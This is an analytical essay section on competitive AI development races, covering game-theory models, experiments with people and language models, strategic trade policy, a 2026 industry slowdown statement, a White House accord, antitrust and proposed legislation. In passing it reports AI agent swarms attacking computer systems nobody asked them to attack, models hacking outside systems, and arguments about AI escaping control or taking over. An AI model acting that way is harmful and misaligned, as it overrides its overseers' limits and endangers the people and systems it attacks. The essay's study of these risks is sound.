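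Other models are less favourable to transparency. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as labs learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) and found two opposing effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and hurry. The models' results differ largely because players can do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 model, labs use it to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up, and this threat makes slowing down possible.

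### What happens when people play the race?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The table gives the payoffs for one round, with Player 1's listed first.

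| | Player 2: Safe | Player 2: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player 1: Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, or both players split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

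Even at the highest risk level, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99.

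The main analysis covered 338 participants from 172 pairs. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the other had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that labs respond to each other, but the analysis cannot prove that one choice caused the next.

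The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

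The experiment gives more support to models in which competitors copy one another's risks than to any claim about the number of labs, because every race had two players. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so the game did not include hazards to others. Unlike the players, real labs employ safety staff, answer to investors and regulators, and make decisions over years rather than minutes.

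In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied widely.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Another 180 races had three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompts.

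A model can choose a move without understanding the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. It was not one of the seven models compared with humans, and stronger models may not make the same errors. Prompts also had a large effect. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, telling a model that its company's executive was highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. An AI agent that helped to run a real lab might be just as sensitive to its instructions, but its choices in this game are poor evidence of how fast that lab would develop AI.

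## What changes when labs compete at home and abroad at once?

A nested contest combines the race between countries with the race between the labs inside each one. In even a very simple version, a country can gain or lose by making its labs act together, depending on what the other country does.

### Six labs in two countries

In a contest, players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets the effort back. In the standard version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. If the prize is worth 100, a player that spends x while the others spend Y in total can expect a net gain of 100x/(x + Y) − x. It keeps spending until one more unit of effort adds only one unit to its expected winnings. With N equal players, each spends 100(N − 1)/N² and gains 100/N² on average, so total effort is 100(N − 1)/N.

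In this invented example, the prize is the profit from leading the world market for AI. Two unitary states would spend 25 each, or 50 in total. If each country instead has three equal labs, and all six compete with one another, they spend 83.3 in total. The extra 33.3 gains neither country anything, since each still wins half the time.

| Arrangement | Total effort | Joint payoff of each country's labs |
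|---|---|---|
| Six labs compete freely | 83.3 | 8.33 |
| The governments split the market equally but leave their labs free | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Each country's labs act as one player, with no deal between the countries | 50 | 25 |
| The governments split the market and each country's labs act as one | 0 | 50 |

A deal that ended all competition between the two countries would therefore remove only a fifth of the effort, because each country's three labs would still compete for their half of the market. Domestic coordination in both countries would remove twice as much effort without any international deal.

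### When does it pay to coordinate?

Suppose only country A makes its three labs act as one, whether by merger, agreement or law. That leaves four players, A and country B's three labs. A's spending falls from 41.7 to 18.75, because its labs no longer try to outspend each other. Each of B's labs responds by raising its spending from 13.9 to 18.75. A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%, and its labs' joint payoff falls from 8.33 to 6.25, even though they spend less than half as much.

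The table shows the joint payoffs of each country's labs, with A's first.

| | B coordinates | B stays fragmented |
|---|---|---|
| **A coordinates** | 25, 25 | 6.25, 18.75 |
| **A stays fragmented** | 18.75, 6.25 | 8.33, 8.33 |

Domestic coordination is a stag hunt, because A does better by coordinating its labs if B does the same, but by leaving them free if B's labs stay fragmented. A should coordinate only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that B will.

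The same pattern holds for other numbers of labs. A country with n labs facing m foreign ones wins with probability n/(n + m), and its labs jointly earn 100n/(n + m)². For a given m, this joint payoff is highest when n equals m. So a country whose rival has many labs has a reason to keep many of its own, even though both countries would gain if both had fewer.

A government may also want things that its labs' profits don't include, such as military strength or political influence. Let Z be the value of this national prize to the country whose lab wins, and suppose the labs ignore it. Against a coordinated B, A wins 75% of the time if its three labs compete freely and 50% if they coordinate. Coordinating raises A's profit by 6.25 but lowers its expected prize by a quarter of Z, so it is no longer worthwhile when Z exceeds 25. If Z is 40, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which A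 gets 45 when both coordinate, 48.75 when only B does, 28.3 when neither does and 16.25 when only A does.

Coordinated labs in these calculations still pursue only profit. A government that took them over might also pursue the national prize. Two such governments would spend (100 + Z)/2 in total, which is more than six free labs spend if Z is above 66.7. Nationalising the labs would then speed up the race.

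### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is the risk of a catastrophe that would harm all sides, since effort in it is wasted but not dangerous. It therefore has no equivalent of Gan's racing hurdle, the amount of risk a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay.

Adding a hazard makes coordination more attractive. Suppose each unit of effort by any lab also causes each country *d* in expected harm, and the labs ignore this harm. If A coordinates alone, total effort falls from 83.3 to 75. Without a national prize, A gains from coordinating whatever B does if *d* is above 0.25. If Z is 40, a *d* slightly above 0.15 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Each country's view of how dangerous the race is could therefore matter more than the exact number of labs.

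The example also assumes that all labs are equally good and that their effort is worthless to anyone else. Real labs differ, and much of their spending goes on products that people use. The example further assumes that each unit of effort costs the same, however much a lab spends. If the cost per unit rose steeply with effort, three cooperating labs could do the same work more cheaply than a single lab, and coordinating alone would be less of a disadvantage.

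### How labs share the winnings

Labs in the example keep whatever they win. In 1991, the economist Shmuel Nitzan studied a more general rule, in which a winning group divides part of its prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's effort. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) uses this rule in a review of theory and laboratory experiments.

If the labs in each group divide the prize in proportion to effort, the contest between the two groups becomes the six-player contest above. Each lab's expected share of the prize equals its share of the two countries' total effort, so borders don't affect how hard it works. If they divide the prize equally, each lab keeps only a third of any winnings from its extra effort, so the labs rely more on one another's effort. In the six-lab example, total effort falls from 83.3 to 16.7.

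Free-riding would therefore slow the race if both countries shared their winnings equally. If only A shared its winnings equally, B's three labs would spend 66.7 and A's labs would spend nothing, because a unit of effort would add only half a unit to the expected winnings of the A lab that spent it. A profit-sharing scheme that slowed American labs could leave them unable to compete with Chinese labs that had no such scheme.

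In theory, free-riding can also give a smaller group an advantage. But when three people competed against five in an experiment by Tamar Kugler and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, the larger group was more likely to win under both equal and proportional sharing. Theory had predicted that under equal sharing, each person in the smaller group would contribute 7.8 and each in the larger group 2.8, giving the smaller group a 63% chance of winning. Under proportional sharing, it predicted that everyone would contribute the same amount, which would favor the larger group.

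Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that a larger group can have a better chance of winning than a smaller one if the difficulty of extra effort rises fast enough for each member. Spreading the work over more people then helps enough to outweigh free-riding. This may be relevant to AI if a lab that is already growing fast finds it hard to hire good researchers or build data centres any faster.

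### Why fighting at home can weaken a country abroad

In the six-lab example, a better model helps a lab against both domestic and foreign rivals, but some actions help it only against domestic ones. An American lab that sues another American lab, or hires away its researchers, does not bring the United States any closer to beating China.

*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) models this case. Each group member divides a fixed amount of time among producing something valuable, competing with other groups for a share of the total output, and competing within their own group for a share of what it gets. The table applies Münster's formula to two groups of three, with equally decisive contests and constant returns to production. The first column gives the portion of a group's winnings that its members fight over instead of sharing equally.

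| Winnings contested within the group | Time spent on internal rivalry | Time spent on external rivalry | Time spent on production |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Half | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| None | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Internal conflict reduces a group's outward effort because both draw on the same limited time. Stronger competition between groups also reduces internal conflict. If groups contest all of the total output instead of half, the share of time members spend fighting each other falls from 73% to 67%. Münster calls this the group cohesion effect. It offers an economic explanation of why an outside threat can unite a group, without assuming that members feel any loyalty.

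Under Münster's model, domestic coordination could carry a danger that is absent from the six-lab example. Labs that stopped fighting each other might use the time they saved to compete with foreign labs. If they also agreed not to outspend each other on research, their total research could still fall. The result depends on how much of their rivalry is research and how much is things like lawsuits and poaching, which can't be determined from either model.

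Both of Münster's effects disappear if the prize is fixed and groups can spend as much as they like. With six labs in two countries and a prize of 100, total effort is again 83.3, but 66.7 of it goes on rivalry within the countries. Real labs are somewhere between fixed resources and unlimited spending, because they can raise more money but cannot quickly create more chips or experienced researchers.

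The order of the contests matters too. If the countries compete first and the winning country's labs then fight over the prize, the second fight will use up much of it. Each lab can expect to keep only 11.1 if its country wins, so all six together spend just 5.6 on the international contest. The winning country's labs then spend 66.7 fighting each other, for a total of 72.2. The economist Indraneel Dasgupta found that groups that can choose the order fight both contests at once. Simultaneous contests seem to describe AI better, since labs compete for customers and staff at home while the international race continues.

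### What people do in group contests

In experiments, people compete harder than these models predict. Sheremeta reports that in some contests between groups of four, participants spent up to five times the predicted amount, with very little free-riding. People also overspend when they compete as individuals, by a median of 72% across 30 experiments.

This may be because participants enjoy winning for its own sake, make mistakes, or care more about beating others than about their earnings. In group contests, they may also want to help their own side. These explanations are hard to separate, but any of them would make a race more intense than the six-lab example suggests.

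Some predictions match people's behavior better. People put in more effort when the winning group divides its prize in proportion to each member's effort than when it divides the prize equally, as Nitzan's rule implies. Stronger players also put in more effort than weaker ones, and sometimes earn less as a result.

Theory has done worst at predicting the effects of group size. Larger groups won more often in every experiment that Sheremeta reviewed on this, including those in which theory favoured the smaller group. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, by Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, tested a model in which neither group size nor letting members punish each other should affect spending. In the experiment, four-person groups spent more than individuals, and when members could punish free-riders, spending reached up to nine times the predicted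 level.

Giving a country's labs the means to discipline one another could intensify the race with other countries. The labs could use those means to enforce a slowdown, but the participants used them to make their side fight harder. Communication within a group can have the same effect. Members who could talk among themselves often coordinated better and then wasted more trying to beat the other group. Groups kept choosing to talk even though it left them with less money. But communication between opposing groups could reduce the conflict and sometimes end it.

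Leaders' incentives also mattered in one experiment, where groups put in the least effort when their leader benefited from low effort and the most when their leader benefited from high effort. So the goals of whoever coordinates a country's labs may matter as much as the coordination itself. But participants in these experiments played for modest sums over a short time, and nobody risked a disaster by trying too hard.

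### Should a government subsidise its labs or restrain them?

Governments also intervene to help their firms win. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s as strategic trade policy, meaning measures that change how a few large firms compete across borders. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) models two firms from different countries that sell the same product in a third. A subsidy makes it profitable for the home firm to produce more, and the foreign firm responds by producing less. The home country can gain more in profit than the subsidy costs its taxpayers.

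But the other government has the same incentive to subsidise. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, illustrate this with invented payoffs for Boeing and Airbus. Without subsidies, America and Europe gain 25 each. If only one subsidises its firm, it gains 35 and the other gains 5. If both do, each gains 10. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Their *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) reaches a similar conclusion about research subsidies, which are closer to what a government might offer an AI lab.

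The best policy changes when a country has several firms. Dixit (1984), in *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries*, extended the theory to this case and found that an export subsidy makes sense only if the home industry does not have too many firms. Rysman (2001), in *Competition Policy as Strategic Trade*, derives a general condition. If demand is linear, price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, and n home firms compete with m unsubsidised foreign firms, the best subsidy per unit is:

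A(m + 1 − n)/(2n(m + 1))

Here A is the demand intercept (the price at which sales would fall to zero) minus the cost of making one unit. If A is 12 and there is one foreign firm, the results are as follows.

| Home firms | Home country's gain without intervention | Best policy | Home country's gain with that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Subsidy of 3 per unit | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | None | 18 |
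| 3 | 17.3 | Tax of 1 per unit | 18 |

A single home firm produces too little to get the most out of the foreign market, so its government gains by encouraging it to produce more. Three home firms produce too much, because each ignores how its sales lower prices for the other two. A tax makes them behave more like one firm. This resembles domestic coordination, except that a country can gain by restraining its own firms even if other countries don't restrain theirs.

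This argument for restraint applies only if the home country has at least two more firms than its rival. With three firms on each side, the formula gives a subsidy of 0.5 per unit, so both governments would still be tempted to subsidize their firms, though less than if each country had only one.

Rysman's model also lets governments use antitrust policy to choose how many firms they have. If subsidies are illegal, each country wants slightly more firms than the other, and the likely result is intense competition. If governments can use subsidies, each chooses one firm and subsidises it heavily. In the nested contest, a country does best by matching its rival's number of labs. The results differ because extra output expands the market in Rysman's model, while extra effort does not enlarge the prize in the contest.

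The result also depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if two firms choose prices instead of quantities, the home government should normally tax exports, even with only one home firm. The tax leads the home firm to charge more, its rival raises its price in response, and both earn more. To apply these models to AI, a government would have to know whether its labs compete mainly by adding computing power or by cutting prices, and they probably do both.

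In trade models, competition among many firms benefits buyers by lowering prices. Competition among labs also makes AI cheaper, but if it makes a catastrophe more likely, buyers could be worse off overall. Trade models leave out that harm, so they are a better guide to which policies will tempt governments than to which policies are wise.

### People playing both labs and governments

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, people act out both levels of the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, teams choose policies and allocate their research without knowing what the others have chosen. They can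 keep their choices secret, and a facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

Teams usually split into national blocs. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their moves jointly without being told to. American companies generally sided with their government too, but often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge far more often than Chinese companies did. When research was public, companies almost always raced each other. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves.

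The behaviour of the Chinese teams shows how players imagined China, and may be weak evidence about real Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The standard game also has only two company teams, so it cannot have rival labs on both sides at once.

Governments usually brought about cooperation by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. The facilitators thought that nationalisation combined with an international agreement gave the best chance of a good outcome, which fits the result in the six-lab example when both countries coordinate. They also found nationalisation easier in China. This was partly due to the rules, which required an American team that tried it to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts.

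Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first.

These findings come mainly from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew something about AI, and in at least 25 games more than half the players were working or training in AI development or governance.

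In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team accepted. The game's design may have encouraged them to go ahead, since deployment came near the end and could win them the game, and a disaster would not affect the players after the game ended.

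## Can a country's labs bind themselves, or be bound, to slow down?

The six-lab example assumed that a country could make its labs act as one, but didn't explain how. A country might rely on the labs' promises, let them make an agreement with one another, pass a law, or merge them into a single national project. Each method gives the individual lab less say than the last. By December 2026, American labs had made promises and members of Congress had proposed laws, but no known rule limited how fast an American lab could develop AI.

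Most of the evidence is American, because Americans argue publicly about slowing down. Chinese officials often guide companies informally, so the government could tell its labs to slow down without foreigners finding out, or claim to have told them when it hadn't.

### Promises without penalties

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about slowing down AI development. More than 1,200 employees had signed it by the next day, and 1,386 by mid-September. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

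Without promising to slow down themselves, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same view among industry leaders, who thought that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk starting one alone.

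The statement commits nobody, but it is useful to a foreign negotiator. The Bonn deal worked because each government already contained people who wanted what foreigners were demanding. A Chinese official who hoped for an American slowdown could now name some people inside the labs who might support one, though most of them do not decide how fast their employers move.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year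 or two to work on alignment, meaning getting models to do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has, so they could check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could let others know whether a lab had slowed down, though they would not slow it down themselves.

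The White House's response was the Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They agreed to four layers of control:

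1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system.

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

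The accord also has no limit on speed, so a lab can race ahead without breaking it. In Gan's model, better safety practices encourage labs to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

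A promise to go slowly would be harder to keep than a promise to hire auditors. In Gan's model, three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, while a lab that gets a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance. One lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so a lab that suspected the others of cheating would have little reason to keep its own promise.

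*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) classifies a public promise as a relatively weak commitment device, because someone who breaks it loses mainly credibility. A strong device changes the payoffs so that keeping the promise is the best choice even if the other side breaks its own. The accord may be slightly stronger than its text suggests, because the government that negotiated it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But Trump wanted the companies to press ahead, so a lab would be unlikely to anger the White House by moving too fast.

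Foreign governments can read the accord, but it does not require companies to publish their audits, so those governments would have to take the companies' word that the controls work. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### An agreement that labs enforce themselves

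Competitors can sometimes keep an agreement without a court or regulator, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement.

If racing is dangerous enough, the agreement can survive no matter how long a firm can hide its progress. At intermediate levels of danger, its survival depends on how quickly each firm notices cheating. The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier example, with a hazard rate of 0.9 and the value of keeping the agreement set at 100. The model's units of time do not correspond to months or years.

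| Delay before the rival notices | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| 0.25 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 1 | 103 |

Cheating becomes profitable once the delay exceeds about 0.6, because the cheater builds a lead in secret and keeps it after the rival starts racing. Outside evaluators could therefore determine whether an agreement holds. Even with unlimited secrecy, though, cheating is worth only about 104, because a disaster would also end the cheater's profits.

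A country's labs cannot bring about an agreement to slow down by themselves, because each firm would still race against a rival that always raced. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows down. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but it is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down.

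Starting positions also matter. In the cooperative version of the game, a firm that starts ahead has to give up its lead. It slows down while the other firm races to catch up, and both go slowly only after the follower has caught up. The follower's speed is harmless because danger depends only on the most advanced firm.

A rule that slowed every lab equally would preserve the leader's advantage, which helps explain why Amodei's proposal met with suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic depends on the terms. An agreement like Fudenberg and Koh's would hurt the leading lab more than its rivals, while a freeze at current positions would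 benefit it greatly.

Delay in reaching an agreement can also make one impossible. If the leader is too far ahead of safety knowledge, it never stops racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Faster safety research and patience make cooperation easier, while investors who want quick returns could make it harder. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though according to Basu it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

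An agreement could also apply only when a particular danger appears. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have labs pause together after tests revealed dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey statement did not cover what a lab should do if its rivals carry on.

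Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, but the American industry has at least five. Each firm would have to watch all the others, and cheating by one could end the agreement. If a lab that is behind can cause a catastrophe of its own, as in Gan's model, letting it race to catch up is no longer safe.

An agreement among American labs does not constrain Chinese ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a Chinese lab that was behind would race until it drew level, and the American labs would then need its cooperation to stay slow. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries. But Beijing might not trust reports from American evaluators who worked inside American labs and had to protect the labs' secrets.

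### Would antitrust law allow it?

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically. They judge others by weighing the harms to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The Justice Department has also challenged an agreement about research. In 1969 it accused America's largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled.

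Sharing safety findings is easier to defend under antitrust law than limiting research. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to work on common standards. He suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. In his model, labs that do less research have more computing power for customers, who can use existing AI models more but wait longer for better ones. His model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers gain overall.

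Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman replied that labs didn't need to wait for one to work on safety. Both may be right, but about different activities. OpenAI could hire evaluators and publish safety research without an agreement with other labs, but a shared limit on research is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. An American waiver might also leave labs exposed elsewhere, since Constantin reported that labs had nobody to ask for an equivalent in Europe.

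On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The argument seems weak, because people who support the same policy have not necessarily agreed to follow it, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about meetings between the companies.

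Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Firms could use a safety exemption to hide an agreement to keep prices high or new competitors out. Guidance is easier to narrow if that happens, but it would not stop customers from suing. It might be enough for labs that want to compare safety tests, though probably not for labs that want to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

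Foreign governments would learn little from either one. Beijing would learn from a waiver that American labs were free to coordinate, but not whether they had. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing America's lead in AI. That argument may help win support in Washington, but it gives Beijing reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

### Laws that a later government could repeal

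A law can punish a lab that speeds up, so the other labs don't have to rely on its goodwill. In June, before Amodei proposed a slowdown, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted a law requiring tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to follow them.

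Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
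| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside labs and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a common rule on speed. It would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. Government evaluators could check compliance during training, which a rule covering only releases would not require.

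Keeping a lab's AI model off the market may deter cheating better than fining the lab. Suppose the prize in Gan's model is worth $100 billion. A lab that secretly gains a year on two rivals raises its chance of winning by about 22 percentage points, which is worth about $22 billion. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, a fine would have to exceed $44 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A government could instead take away much of the prize by blocking the lab's AI model from sale. But the lab could still use the blocked model for its own research, unless the law also covered internal use.

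None of these proposals had become law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Congress also could not stop a later Congress from repealing a law it passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, a few months before a presidential election.

A future president might be able to get around the act without repealing it. The act would let the government limit the growth of capabilities, but officials who wanted to race could leave that power unused, set a limit too high to matter, appoint a sympathetic regulator or cut the number of evaluators. Foreign governments would find this weak enforcement much harder to see than a repeal, which Congress would have to debate and vote on.

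How much confidence a foreign government needs in the law depends on what it would lose if the law failed. In the six-lab stag hunt, a country gains by coordinating its labs if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other country will do so, so a law with even odds of surviving the next election would be enough. In the RAND example with c = 3, a country should stay on the careful path only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will do the same, so the same law would not be enough.

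State laws could make a reversal harder. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so those laws would remain if Congress repealed a federal law. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI presented recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies as a warning. But states cannot make treaties, and the Trump administration has been trying to weaken their AI laws.

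### A single national project

A government could end competition between its labs by merging their most advanced work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. A government that wanted to slow down could use the same structure.

If a country had only one project, a single person or agency would set the pace of research, and there would be no domestic rival to gain a lead over by cheating. The government would also have fewer sites to protect from spies and fewer companies to monitor. A foreign government could bargain with one organisation rather than five that might each react differently to an agreement.

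Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project to win the race would defeat its own purpose. They start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to fear the project as a threat to its survival.

A nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It might judge that a limited strike, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, was less dangerous than permanently losing its nuclear deterrent. Or it might steal the research and keep up. Better security would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer steal the technology. Gathering the work in one place would also give the attacker a better target.

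Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the two sides would be so close that neither could spare time for safety.

They also argue that a race makes loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely quickly, because otherwise other countries would have time to catch up or intervene. Such rapid improvement would leave very little time to develop better ways of controlling the AI. A technology powerful enough to overwhelm foreign armies would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if it escaped control.

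Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country and end the democracy it was meant to protect from China. Control might rest with one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, and Katzke and Futerman think whoever held it would find a coup far easier to carry out. Racing increases this risk because it calls for speed and secrecy, which limit public oversight.

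An agreement could change a country's decision to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders think that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. If they hold back, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. They would go ahead. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, they would do better to hold back.

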